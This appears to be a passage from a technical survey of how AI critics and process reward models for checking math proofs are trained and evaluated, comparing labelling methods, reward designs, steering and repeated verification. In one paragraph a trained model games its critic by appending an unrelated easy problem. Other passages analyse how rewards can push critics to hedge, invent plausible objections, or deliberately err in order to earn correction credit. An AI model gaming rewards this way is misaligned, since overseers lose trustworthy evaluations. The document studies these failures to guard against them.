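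When the PRM strongly disagrees with a label, the method assumes that the label is usually wrong. Xie and colleagues justify this by saying that little noise remains after the first stage. Their own check against human labels makes that doubtful, because the share of labels that matched the human ones rose only from 66.5% to 69.3% for the model that wrote the continuations in the training data.

Even so, the PRM improved on ProcessBench, which has its own human labels. Its average balanced F1 rose from 30.4 with the raw labels to 44.3 after the first stage and 57.4 after the second. (The accuracies reported for the first stage imply an average nearer 47.) The PRM now scored the conversion to 23 at 89.1 and the claim about 481 at 35.8.

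Most of the gain came from locating more errors. On Omni-MATH, error accuracy rose from 12.9 to 32.9, while correct accuracy rose only from 54.6 to 61.9. The final PRM still rejected 38% of the correct solutions, compared with 14% for the PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on human labels, although the two have almost the same average balanced F1. Labels that wrongly mark a correct step as an error may be harder to fix, because a failed continuation contains no explicit sign that the step was correct.

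### Checking many times without an answer key

Continuation labels require a known answer, which rules out proofs and many open questions. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this requirement by using more computation for checking. They generated eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematical problems and had Qwen3-32B check every solution 16 times without the answer. The majority verdict on each step became its label. For each solution, they then selected one written check that agreed with the majority on every step, and trained a 14-billion-parameter PRM on these checks.

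They compared this with several other ways of producing the checks. The table gives the average balanced F1 on ProcessBench for a PRM that outputs only verdicts and for one that also writes its reasons.

| How the checker produced the labels | Verdicts only | Verdicts with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One check, then a critique and revision of it | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| 16 checks, majority vote on the whole solution | 66.6 | 65.0 |
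| 16 checks, majority vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| One check with the right answer available | 66.4 | 63.2 |

Voting on each step did slightly better than giving the checker the right answer. Rahman and colleagues say a known answer distracts the checker from the steps, so it accepts flawed steps when the final answer is right and rejects sound steps when the final answer is wrong. That agrees with Srivatsa and colleagues' finding that Qwen2.5-Math-72B forced solutions to fit the reference answer. But the voting method used 16 checks and the method with the answer used only one, so the comparison doesn't show that the answer itself does harm.

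Rahman and colleagues also labelled 788 steps by hand without seeing the automatic labels. The majority vote matched the hand labels on 89% of the steps, and a single check matched them on 76%. If the 16 checks had made independent mistakes, a majority would have been right about 98% of the time. The checks therefore probably tend to fail on the same steps, and voting can't correct an error that most of them make. A stronger checker helps too. With a 14-billion-parameter checker, the PRM trained on the majority labels scored 65.1 instead of 67.5.

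The checker was told to mark a step incorrect if it had any errors or omissions, which could make the PRM strict. Rahman and colleagues report only balanced F1, so we can't tell whether a PRM trained on these labels flags too many steps or too few.

Their critics were too easy to satisfy in one respect. When they used the critics to reward a model for solving problems, the model learned to end its answers with an unrelated problem it could already solve, and the critic gave full marks. Rules about answer format stopped this. With those rules, training with the PRM that writes out its reasons raised average accuracy on six benchmarks to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for rewards based on the right answer. That PRM was the better source of rewards, although it had scored lower on ProcessBench than the PRM that gives only verdicts.

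### Labels from a proof checker

*LeanPRM* (2026) takes its labels from the proof assistant Lean. It pairs each step of a written proof with a line of Lean code and labels the step correct if Lean accepts that line. Lean doesn't accept a claim without a justification, so the labels mark the first unjustified step, even if its claim is true.

The strict rule may explain why the resulting critic does poorly on ProcessBench, where, according to the paper, a missing justification counts as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. The paper attributes most of the gap to this difference in rules but does not test the explanation. As training went on, the critic flagged more steps before the one the experts had marked, with 158 of these early flags after 532 training updates, 236 after 1,282 and 379 after 1,332. These counts don't distinguish flags on true but unjustified steps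 from false alarms on sound ones. Most of the increase also came within the last 50 updates, which is fast for a gradual adjustment to a stricter rule.

Lean also produces labels that are mathematically wrong. One proof correctly uses the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but the matching line of code refers to the theorem in a form that the installed version of Lean's library does not accept. Lean rejected the line, so the correct step got the label "theorem misapplication". A critic trained on many such labels would learn to object to correct steps because of faults in their translation into Lean.

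## Rewards that pay for real errors and not for invented ones

A PRM learns to predict the label on each step. A generative critic also writes out its reasons, which first-error labels don't cover, and developers often train it by reinforcement learning. The critic writes several critiques of the same solution, a rule or another model gives each one a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring critiques more likely. If an invented error gets the same reward as a real one, training won't teach the critic to tell them apart.

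Developers mainly use three rewards, which check different amounts of the critique:

- a verdict reward, for judging correctly whether the solution is sound
- an index reward, for naming exactly the first wrong step, or −1 if there is none
- a meta-verification reward, for objections that hold up when a second model checks them

The flawed cosine solution from the first section has the label 2 because the identity in paragraph 2 lacks a minus sign. Suppose one critic objects to the missing sign, a second misreads 208 as 218 and so objects to paragraph 2, and a third objects to the true statement in paragraph 0. A verdict reward gives all three full credit. An index reward credits the two critics that chose paragraph 2, and a meta-verification reward credits only the one that found the missing sign.

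### Paying for the verdict

Suppose a verdict reward gives 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. A critic that rejects every solution gets half the maximum reward on a balanced set, and 65% on a set with the same share of flawed solutions as ProcessBench. To do better, it has to tell sound solutions from flawed ones. Its best policy is to reject whenever an error is more likely than not, even if it can't find one. It then has to write some objection, and it gets the same reward whether or not that objection is true.

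The proofs that Kong and colleagues collected suggest how often a reward based only on the verdict would reward bad explanations. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but it both rejected the proof and matched the experts' explanation for only 55.1%. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore came with a wrong or incomplete explanation. Across the eleven models and settings in the study, that share ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 27% for GPT-5.5 at a lower setting. These figures overstate how often the critics invented errors, because some of the critics will have found part of the real one.

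A verdict reward can still make a critic much better at judging solutions. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used one in the first of its two training stages. On the MATH problems, the reward raised the share of right verdicts by a critic built on Qwen2.5-3B from 66.5% to 78.7%. During training on GSM8K, the critic improved on both right and wrong answers and did not drift towards a single verdict. However, the labels came from the answer key, so the critic also earned reward for passing solutions that reach the right answer by wrong steps.

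### Paying for the exact step

An index reward is 1 if the critic's answer matches the first-error label and 0 otherwise. The expected reward for an answer is therefore the probability that it is the label, so the best answer is the most probable index.

Suppose a critic estimates a 60% chance that a solution contains an error, with the first error equally likely to be in any of four steps. Naming one of those steps earns 0.15 on average, while answering −1 (no error) earns 0.40. Reporting no error therefore earns the most, even though the critic rates an error as more likely than not. If the reward depended only on the verdict, the critic would do better to reject the solution, which would earn 0.60 on average.

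More generally, let q be the probability of an error, spread evenly over k steps. Naming a step is the better choice only if q/k > 1 − q, or equivalently q > k/(k + 1). This threshold is 80% for four steps and 90% for nine. An index reward can therefore teach a critic to stay silent about errors it suspects but can't locate.

A developer can lower this threshold by reducing the reward for passing a correct solution. If that reward is c instead of 1, naming a step has the higher expected reward when q/k is greater than c(1 − q), so the threshold becomes ck/(1 + ck). In the example, the critic should name a step if c is below 0.15/0.40, or 0.375. The table shows how sure the critic must be that there is an error before it should name a step.

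| Payment for passing a correct solution | Error pinned to one step | Error among four steps | Error among nine steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 67% | 82% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 50% | 69% |

No single reward for correct silence suits every case. A reward of 0.25 restores the 50% threshold when the critic suspects four steps, but it also makes the critic flag a single suspicious step that is probably correct. Partial credit for rejecting a flawed solution at the wrong step has a similar effect. In the example, partial credit of 0.6 raises the expected reward for naming a step to 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.42, just above the 0.40 for silence, but it also rewards guesses about the location.

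Removing half of the correct solutions from the training set has the same effect on the total reward as halving the reward for passing them. Training mostly on flawed solutions therefore pushes the critic to flag errors more often, even when the reward for passing a correct solution is 1.

### A critic trained on the exact step

In *DeepCritic*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic with an index reward. They had noticed that models often repeat a solution's own calculation and then approve it, so they first taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to check steps more thoroughly. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, wrote the training examples. It critiqued each step in a sample of PRM800K solutions, then wrote a second critique that either checked the step by a different method or looked for faults in the first critique. The team kept a solution only if the second critiques agreed with the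 human label on every step, and merged each pair of critiques into one.

This produced about 4,500 examples. In them, the initial critiques marked 565 of the 4,100 wrong steps as correct and 738 of the 23,706 sound steps as wrong, and the later critiques corrected these mistakes. The smaller model could therefore learn from examples of withdrawn objections as well as missed errors.

Reinforcement learning then gave the critic a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the label and 0 if it didn't. One version trained on 40,700 solutions from PRM800K, and another on 14,200 solutions with labels inferred from continuations. The table gives error accuracy, then correct accuracy, for a single reading of each solution.

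| Critic | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 29.0 / 82.4 | 23.2 / 86.0 | 15.0 / 86.4 | 15.4 / 80.9 | 32.7 |
| After the written examples | 43.5 / 92.7 | 47.0 / 87.7 | 32.8 / 76.7 | 30.2 / 75.1 | 52.4 |
| Index reward, continuation labels | 56.5 / 94.3 | 57.4 / 77.3 | 49.8 / 68.4 | 45.8 / 64.3 | 61.9 |
| Index reward, human labels | 60.9 / 94.3 | 64.3 / 84.2 | 52.3 / 72.9 | 48.0 / 71.0 | 66.3 |

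The written examples account for more of the gain than the reinforcement learning does. Yang and colleagues report slightly higher headline figures, 54.1 before reinforcement learning and 67.1 after it, because their averages include two other test sets.

The index reward did not stop this critic from flagging errors. On Omni-MATH, the version trained with human labels located about 135 more errors than before reinforcement learning and rejected about 10 more correct solutions. This may be because the critic became better at locating errors and so concentrated its suspicion on fewer steps. The training data may also have encouraged flagging, since most of the labelled solutions in PRM800K are flawed. Yang and colleagues did not vary the reward or the mix of data, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

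The critic trained on continuation labels located about 118 more errors on Omni-MATH but rejected about 26 more correct solutions. This fits the earlier finding that such labels often mark correct steps on hard problems as wrong, although the two training sets also differ in size and in the problems they contain.

A match on the index is weak evidence that the critic's reasons are right. Yang and colleagues print a complete critique of a solution that gets 3 as the remainder when 2⁸ is divided by 5. The right answer is 1. Step 3 states that multiplying the remainders of 2ⁿ and 2ⁿ⁺¹ gives the remainder of 2ⁿ⁺². This fails for n = 0, where 1 × 2 = 2 but 2² leaves 4. The critic objects to a claim about 2⁸ that the step doesn't make, then marks the step correct.

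The critique then rejects step 4 for miscalculating 2⁸ and says the work up to 2⁷ is correct. But step 4 also gives the remainders of 2⁵ and 2⁷ as 3 and 4, when they are 2 and 3. If the human label is 4, this critique earns the full reward even though it accepted two wrong remainders.

### Paying for better answers

An objection can also be judged by whether it helps someone correct the solution. Yang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B revise its answers to 500 MATH problems using the critic's comments. Its accuracy rose from 77.0% to 82.0%, because 7.0% of the answers changed from wrong to right and 2.0% from right to wrong. With comments from the untrained 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell to 76.2%. This test can also reward a critic for solving the problem itself and passing on the answer. Yang and colleagues saw this with a small DeepSeek reasoning model and reported its results separately.

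Xi and colleagues built the training reward from such revisions. A critic comments on an answer, a fixed model revises it, and the reward comes from checking the revision against the answer key. In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a similar reward to train the model that receives criticism and has to decide whether to change its answer. Their criticism came from templates that challenge the answer, ask for a check or express approval, and it contained no information about the problem.

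The possible outcomes are the same in both cases, but the rewards differ. Suppose the original answer is right with probability p and a different, revised answer is right with probability s. A reward then favours revision only if s is above a threshold that depends on p, which the last column gives.

| Reward | Wrong answer corrected | Right answer kept | Right answer spoiled | Answer wrong both times | Revision pays if s is above |
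|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised answer is right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | p |
| Change in correctness | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | p |
| Xi and colleagues' correction reward | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2p |
| Xu and colleagues' four-case reward | 1 | 0.6 | −1 | −0.1 | about 1.45p |

The last threshold comes from comparing the expected reward for revising, s − p − 0.1(1 − p − s), with the expected reward for keeping the answer, 0.6p − 0.1(1 − p). The difference is 1.1s − 1.6p, which is positive only if s is greater than about 1.45p. If the original answer has a 40% chance of being right (p) and the alternative a 50% chance (s), revising is the better choice under a reward for the final answer but not under the four-case reward.

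Xi and colleagues tested the other three rewards on GSM8K, and the critics behaved largely as expected from the thresholds. Rewards for a right revised answer or for the change in correctness made the critic conservative, so it rarely spoiled right answers but also corrected few wrong ones. The model being criticised already solved 66% of the problems, so leaving an answer alone was usually safe. The correction reward, which gives only 0.2 for keeping a right answer, made the critic aggressive. It led to more corrections but did not reduce the number of right answers spoiled. Each of these rewards improved the critic's verdicts on either right or wrong answers and worsened them on the other group.

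To solve this, the team trained the critic on verdicts before rewarding revisions, and kept a smaller verdict reward in the second stage. They also penalized the critic for drifting from what it had learned in the first stage. On MATH, the critic built on Qwen2.5-3B gave the right verdict 82.8% of the time, and accuracy after revision was 48.6%, compared with 36.9% without a critic. Without the second-stage verdict reward and penalty, verdict accuracy fell to 77.7% and accuracy after revision to 47.3%.

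Xu and colleagues tested their reward on science questions, most of them in chemistry, biology and earth science. Average accuracy after criticism rose from 38.15% to 51.49% for Qwen3.5-4B and from 45.40% to 55.59% for Qwen3.5-9B. These results include the effect of a separate model that reconsiders the candidate answers at the end and picks one. An ablation for Qwen3.5-9B measures how much this final step contributes.

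| Version | Wrong to right (%) | Right to wrong (%) | Accuracy after criticism (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.78 | 2.68 | 45.40 |
| Reward for the final answer only | 3.89 | 3.72 | 45.03 |
| Four-case reward with all its weights | 8.11 | 1.68 | 53.00 |
| The same, with the final model added | 13.54 | 4.58 | 55.59 |

The four-case reward alone produced more corrections and spoiled fewer right answers. The final model made many more corrections, but it also spoiled more right answers than the untrained system did, so claims that the full system protects right answers need qualification.

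The weights give a larger reward for correcting a wrong first answer (1) than for keeping a right one (0.6), so a model trained on both answers could increase its reward by getting the first one wrong and then correcting it. Xu and colleagues reduce this risk by directing the training mainly at the second answer. First-answer accuracy fell slightly for the smaller model, from an average of 39.2% to 37.9%, and rose slightly for the larger one.

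### Paying for objections that hold up

Revision rewards need an answer key, which proofs don't have, so Shao and colleagues reward a critic of proofs partly for the quality of its objections. In their grading scheme, a proof scores 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if its overall logic is sound but it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal error or a serious gap.

Their basic reward of 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the critic's score and s the experts', lets a critic hedge as well as invent errors. A critic that gives every proof 0.5 earns at least half the maximum reward each time, and the full reward when the experts also give 0.5. When the critic is unsure, its best score is the median of the scores it considers possible, weighted by their probability, so it should give 0 only if it is more than 50% sure that the proof deserves 0.

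To test the reasons, Shao and colleagues asked mathematicians to grade the critic's analyses. The grade depended on whether the reported problems existed and whether they justified the score. A meta-verifier then learned by reinforcement learning to predict these grades. The critic's new reward multiplies three terms:

reward = format × score × meta

The format term is 1 if the critic summarises the problems and gives a score in the required form, and 0 otherwise. The score term is the basic reward, and the meta term is the meta-verifier's grade of 0, 0.5 or 1. In the first section's example, the critic that reports a nonexistent algebra slip instead of the gap in the induction now gets 1 × 1 × 0 = 0, and one that reports the gap gets 1. Hedging with a score of 0.5 also becomes less attractive, because the critic must find real minor faults to justify it.

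Multiplication can still favour passing a proof that the critic thinks is probably flawed. For the critic that is 60% sure of an error, let h be the probability that its objection holds up if the proof is flawed. Rejecting the proof earns about 0.6h and passing it earns up to 0.4, so rejection is the better choice only if h is above two-thirds. In this example, the index reward corresponds to h = 1/4. A critic that can identify a fatal flaw has a better chance of being rewarded under meta-verification, because the flaw need not be the earliest one.

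Adding the meta term raised the average quality rating of the critic's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 on held-out proofs, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same, as expected if the reward improves the critic's reasons without changing its verdicts. But the meta-verifier that gave these ratings also supplied the training reward, so the rating would rise even if the critic had only learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly. The increase is therefore weak evidence that the critic invents fewer errors.

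Shao and colleagues also used the critic to train a model that writes proofs and assesses them. The assessment matters because a model asked to write and judge a proof in one go tended to approve proofs in which the separate critic easily found flaws. Their reward weights the quality of the proof at 0.76 and the self-assessment, which must match the critic's score and pass meta-verification, at 0.24. A worthless proof can still receive 0.24 if the model identifies its real problems, but it receives nothing if the model calls it perfect.

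Outside mathematicians indirectly checked the whole system by grading its selected proofs. They gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition and judged five of its six solutions from the 2025 IMO fully correct. The proofs for all the fully solved problems had passed 64 separate readings by the model. This suggests that the critic's approval is informative, but the system also used a lot of computation to generate and revise proofs, so the results don't isolate the effect of meta-verification.

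### How much the extra reward adds

Kong and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training an open model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, to check proofs, first with a verdict reward and then with one based on meta-verification. The meta-verifier, gpt-oss-120b, compares the critic's verdict, error location and reasons with an expert's analysis of the same proof. The team then added other components one at a time and tested each version on 94 proofs kept out of training.

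| Critic | Valid proofs accepted (%) | Invalid proofs rejected (%) | Balanced F1 on verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| Verdict reward | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.4 |
| Meta-verification reward | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.0 |
| With more expert-marked hard proofs | 56.8 | 79.8 | 66.4 |
| With repaired proofs as correct examples | 81.4 | 77.0 | 79.1 |
| With eight readings that must all accept | 79.4 | 85.0 | 82.1 |
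| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for comparison | 65.0 | 75.8 | 69.9 |
| GPT-5.5 at its highest setting, for comparison | 63.2 | 80.0 | 70.6 |

Replacing the verdict reward with meta-verification raised balanced F1 by 2.6 points, a difference of only a few judgements on 94 proofs. The new reward is mainly meant to improve the critic's reasons, but the table reports only verdict scores, so it can't show whether the reasons improved.

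The mix of valid and invalid proofs made a larger difference. The hard proofs that experts marked were mostly invalid, and training on more of them made the critic reject 43% of valid proofs. The derivation above predicts this effect when correct work is scarce in the training data. Kong and colleagues then used the experts' suggested corrections to repair about 1,200 flawed proofs, checked the repairs with strong models and added them as valid examples. Balanced F1 rose from 66.4 to 79.1, the biggest gain from any single change.

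The final critic beat GPT-5.5 by 11.5 points when it read each proof eight times, and by 8.5 points, with a score of 79.1, when it read each proof once. Some of this lead may come from familiarity with the benchmark's problems, because the training data included many other proofs of them. Kong and colleagues claim that the critic generalises to unseen proofs, which is a weaker claim than generalising to unseen theorems.

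### When the meta-verifier is wrong

Meta-verification shifts trust from the critic to the model that checks it. If the meta-verifier approves invented objections, training will teach the critic to produce the kind that gets approved. In the earlier example, a critic that can't find the error still gets a higher expected reward by rejecting the proof if the meta-verifier approves more than two-thirds of its invented objections.

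Kong and colleagues found that their meta-verifier, gpt-oss-120b, agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. It had the expert's analysis, so it mostly had to compare two explanations. When the same model had to judge proofs unaided, it rejected only 38.7% of the invalid ones. The high agreement therefore depends heavily on the expert's analysis and is not a valid estimate for a meta-verifier that works without one.

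Shao and colleagues' meta-verifier is given only the problem, the proof and the critic's analysis. They argue that checking a reported problem is easier than finding it, which is plausible for a specific claim such as a wrong calculation. They relied on this to produce new training labels automatically. They had the model analyse each proof many times and kept an objection only if most of several meta-checks confirmed it. In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced human ones entirely. They report that the labels agreed well with expert judgements, but give no figure.

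Pedantic objections are harder to handle because they can be true without justifying the rejection of a proof. In Kong and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict about things like conventional omissions, equivalent formulations and notation. Sun's critic similarly rejected two kernel proofs over an unstated assumption that specialists take for granted. A meta-verifier could easily confirm such an objection. If experts supply the score, the critic still loses its reward for rejecting a valid proof. But if the labels are automatic, the confirmed objection can become the label, and the next critic learns to be too strict in the same way.

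The opposite danger is a critic that learns to write persuasive explanations of errors that don't exist. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVerifier-M1*, raise this concern about critics that check whether an image matches its description. Their critic draws a box around the faulty region instead of writing an explanation for another model to judge, and a simple rule measures how much the box overlaps the correct one. Persuasive writing can't affect the score, but a correct box, like a correct step index, doesn't prove that the critic understood the fault.

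In their experiments, the two kinds of reward worked about equally well. One model's accuracy on a test of image checking was 66.1% after training with boxes and 66.2% with judged explanations, and another's was 67.1% and 67.0%. The model that judged explanations used more memory and time. The results show no sign that the critics learned to fool it, but the runs lasted only 80 training steps, which may be too few for this to appear.

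Zhang, Liu and colleagues also question multiplying the verdict and location rewards. If the verdict is wrong, the product is zero, so a weak critic learns little about locating errors. They separated the two tasks, training the verdict on all images and the location on flawed images only. This also removes the incentive to stay silent about possible errors, because a critic that is 60% sure of an error can learn to reject the work in the first task and name the likeliest place in the second, where it must give a location. Separating the tasks raised accuracy by less than one point for both models, from 66.1% to 66.8% and from 67.1% to 68.0%.

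## Changing how strict a critic is

Without retraining a critic, developers can also change how readily it rejects work. They can reword its instructions, alter its internal state while it runs, or have it read the same work several times and choose a rule for combining the verdicts.

The simplest way to change how strict a critic is is to reword its prompt. Zhou and colleagues compared the standard ProcessBench prompt with one that tells the critic to recalculate each step and "be as critical as possible". On the MATH problems, the new prompt raised the share of first errors that Qwen3-8B located from 58.4% to 66.8%, and the share of correct solutions it accepted from 83.0% to 85.0%. For the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the new prompt did more harm than good. The critic located about 21 more first errors among the 594 flawed solutions but rejected about 105 more of the 406 correct ones. Its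 balanced F1 still rose, from 24.7 to 27.5, because its error accuracy was far lower than its accuracy on correct solutions, and F1 depends more on the lower rate.

### A signal of strictness inside the model

A generative critic usually writes one paragraph about each step of a solution, with a blank line between paragraphs. Zhou and colleagues noticed that these paragraphs often seemed to justify a verdict the critic had already reached. This is possible because the prompt contains the whole solution, so the model has processed every step before it starts writing.

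They looked for the verdict in the critic's hidden state, the list of numbers that a language model computes for each piece of text at each of its layers. They examined the state at the blank line just before the critic discusses a step, and built a "steering vector" from it as follows:

1. They took 500 flawed solutions with automatic first-error labels and had the critic read each one 16 times, with some randomness in its wording.
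2. They kept a solution only if at least one reading accepted it and at least one named the right step.
3. In those readings, they found the paragraph about the wrong step and recorded the hidden state at the blank line before it.
4. They averaged the states before true rejections, averaged the states before false acceptances, and subtracted the second average from the first.

The researchers kept only solutions that had received both verdicts from the critic, so the difference should mostly reflect the verdict instead of the topic or the kind of error. They built a leniency vector in the same way from 500 correct solutions, subtracting the critic's average state before false rejections from its average state before true acceptances.

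To make the critic stricter, the researchers add a multiple of the strictness vector to the hidden state at each blank line, then rescale the result to the hidden state's original length. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, averaging (0.2, 0.9) before true rejections and (0.6, 0.5) before false acceptances. The strictness vector would be the first average minus the second, (−0.4, 0.4). Adding it to a state of (0.6, 0.5) gives (0.2, 0.9), the average before true rejections. Rescaling shrinks this to about (0.17, 0.76) without changing its direction.

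On the MATH problems, the strictness vector made Qwen3-8B accept 33.3% fewer flawed solutions, and the leniency vector made it reject 56.5% fewer correct ones. These are the best results from a sweep over layers and strengths on the same problems, so they probably overstate the effect. The effect was concentrated around layer 22 of the model's 36.

Steering also changed the critic's reasoning. In the bandage problem from the first section, the steered critic redid the arithmetic and got x + 59. In another problem, the critic had copied the solution's equation a⁴ − 152a² + 196 = 0 without checking it. After steering, it expanded the expression itself and found that the middle coefficient should be −197. In both cases the model could do the calculation but had not tried before it was steered. Steering is less likely to help when a critic doesn't know enough to recognise the flaw.

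### Why the same push everywhere only trades errors

Uniform steering applies the same vector at every blank line of every critique, so it makes the critic more likely to reject sound steps as well as wrong ones. Small increases in the chance of a false alarm at each step add up over a long solution, because one false alarm is enough to reject the whole solution. In a flawed solution, the critic may also stop at a sound step before it reaches the real error.

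VerifySteer, Zhou and colleagues' method, steers selectively. A small neural network, or probe, uses the critic's hidden state for the prompt to estimate the probability that the solution is fully correct. For Qwen3-8B on ProcessBench, VerifySteer applies the strictness vector if this probability is 0.5 or less and the leniency vector if it is 0.7 or more. Between those values, the critic runs normally. VerifySteer also skips any blank line whose hidden state already points far enough in the chosen direction.

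Routing by solution can improve both rates because the probe adds information about which solutions are likely to be wrong. With uniform steering, Qwen3-8B located about as many first errors as with selective strict steering, but it accepted far fewer correct solutions. Zhou and colleagues trained the probe, which is in effect a second critic, on several thousand labelled examples, so their description of the method as training-free applies only to the main model.

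The table compares VerifySteer with a strict prompt and with a majority vote over several readings. The ProcessBench figures are averages over its four problem sets.

| Test and critic | Method | First errors located (%) | Correct solutions accepted (%) | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench, Qwen3-8B | Strict prompt | 60.6 | 83.2 | 69.9 |
| | Majority of four readings | 64.3 | 82.8 | 72.2 |
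| | VerifySteer | 63.7 | 83.7 | 72.3 |
| Hard2Verify, Qwen3-8B with long reasoning | Strict prompt | 18.0 | 78.6 | 29.1 |
| | Majority of eight readings | 18.8 | 92.1 | 31.2 |
| | VerifySteer | 21.5 | 76.2 | 33.4 |
| Hard2Verify, FARE-20B | Its usual prompt | 28.5 | 76.2 | 41.5 |
| | Majority of eight readings | 28.3 | 87.3 | 42.7 |
| | VerifySteer | 37.3 | 81.0 | 51.1 |

VerifySteer matches majority voting on ProcessBench with about a quarter of the computation. The clearest gain is for FARE-20B, a model that three of the same researchers and others had fine-tuned from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B to judge answers. With steering, it located 59 of the 158 first errors in Hard2Verify, up from 45, and accepted 34 of the 42 correct solutions, up from 32.

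Steering and majority voting are harder to rank for Qwen3-8B on Hard2Verify. With steering, the critic located about four more errors than with a majority vote, but it also rejected about seven more correct solutions. Steering has the higher balanced F1 because the critic's error accuracy is so low, but a user who mostly wants to avoid false alarms would prefer the vote. With either method, the critic misses or misplaces about four in five errors.

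The ProcessBench results may also overstate how well the method works. Zhou and colleagues chose which layers to steer partly based on performance on the benchmark's GSM8K problems, and they used different steering strengths for the easier and harder sets. Someone checking a mixed batch of solutions may not know in advance which strength to use.

### Rejecting on any objection

A critic's verdict on the same proof varies from one reading to the next, so the rule for combining verdicts also affects how strict the critic is. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reject a proof if any one of several checks finds a flaw.

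Suppose each check has a 50% chance of catching the error in a flawed proof and a 5% chance of objecting to a sound one. If a critic runs eight independent checks and rejects a proof when any of them objects, it would catch the error in 99.6% of flawed proofs (1 − 0.5⁸) but also reject 33.7% of sound ones (1 − 0.95⁸).

A majority vote has nearly the opposite effect. If a single check catches a subtle error 30% of the time, at least one of eight independent checks will catch it 94% of the time, but five or more will catch it only 6% of the time. Voting therefore removes occasional false alarms but also discards hard errors that only a few checks catch. This fits the Hard2Verify results above, where a majority vote raised correct accuracy by more than ten points and left error accuracy almost unchanged.

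Huang and colleagues tried three ways of organising the checks. The simplest reads the whole proof repeatedly. Another divides the proof into short chunks and checks each one in the context of the whole. The third, progressive verification, checks the whole proof, then its halves, then its quarters, and stops as soon as it finds an error. With three rounds, it uses at most seven checks. All three use prompts that tell the critic to accept work with only minor, easily fixable mistakes, which should limit false alarms.

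On 1,000 graded olympiad proofs, progressive verification raised the share of flawed proofs that GPT-5-mini rejected from about 66% to 81.6%, and lowered the share of valid proofs it accepted from 91.7% to 85.0%. These figures measure only whether the verdict was correct, so a critic gets credit for rejecting a flawed proof even if it objects to the wrong step. On a sample of 300 of the proofs, progressive verification reached a balanced F1 of 0.85 at 2.4 times the cost of a single full reading, while twelve full readings reached 0.87 at twelve times the cost.

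A user can also limit false alarms by requiring each objection to be specific. In *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a system in which many AI agents work on research mathematics, the reviewer has to tie each defect to a section or claim. One concrete fatal defect is enough to reject a proof, and general statements that the proof looks fine don't outweigh the defect.

The rule doesn't always make a critic much stricter. When Kong and colleagues required all eight readings to accept a proof, for example, their trained critic's acceptance rate for valid proofs fell by only two points.

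### Checks that make the same mistakes

Eight readings by one model are far from independent, because a model that misses an error once is likely to miss it again. Suppose half of all errors are easy and the critic catches each of them 90% of the time, while the other half are hard and it catches each of them 10% of the time. One reading catches 50% of errors on average. Eight readings catch almost all of the easy errors but only 57% of the hard ones, for an average of about 78%, compared with 99.6% if the readings were independent. If the critic has no chance of recognising the hard errors, more readings won't help catch them.

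False alarms also grow more slowly with repeated checks when they are concentrated in a few proofs. If one sound proof in ten contains an odd phrase that draws an objection half the time, and the others never draw one, the false alarm rate is 5% with one check and only about 10% with eight.

Two studies of language models as judges measured how much their mistakes overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. He used a standard formula for the number of independent votes that a panel is worth:

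effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel is equivalent to 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2, independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas the expected number would be less than one if their errors were independent. Adding judges with the same correlation could never raise the total above about 2.6 votes.

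*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten open models comparing pairs of answers were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Changing the model family, the prompt style or the random seed used in training didn't eliminate the errors they shared. Two judges that differed only in training seed had more strongly correlated errors than the average pair of different models.

These studies didn't test proofs, and the formula measures how much averaging votes reduces random error, not the chance that at least one check finds a flaw. But experiments on proofs show similar limits. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) had gpt-oss-120b judge each proof many times and rejected a proof when the share of negative verdicts passed a threshold. For any fixed limit on how many valid proofs could be rejected, the share of invalid proofs rejected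 levelled off as the number of judgments per proof grew.

Nie and colleagues argue that changing the threshold only moves a critic along a fixed curve, on which catching more errors means rejecting more sound work. To get a better curve, they used one prompt to search a proof and its parts for possible errors, and another to judge whether each one was real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. The same model was much better at judging a proposed error than a whole proof. On research-level problems, it ranked a random positive case above a random negative one about 90% of the time for proposed errors and 68% for whole proofs.

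### False alarms that were real errors

When a critic finds an error the annotators missed, the benchmark counts it as a false alarm. To see how often this happens, Huang and colleagues read proofs that the benchmark labelled valid but progressive verification had rejected, and sorted the objections by hand.

| Critic | Proofs reviewed | Unfounded objection | Minor flaw | Critical error in the proof |
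|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
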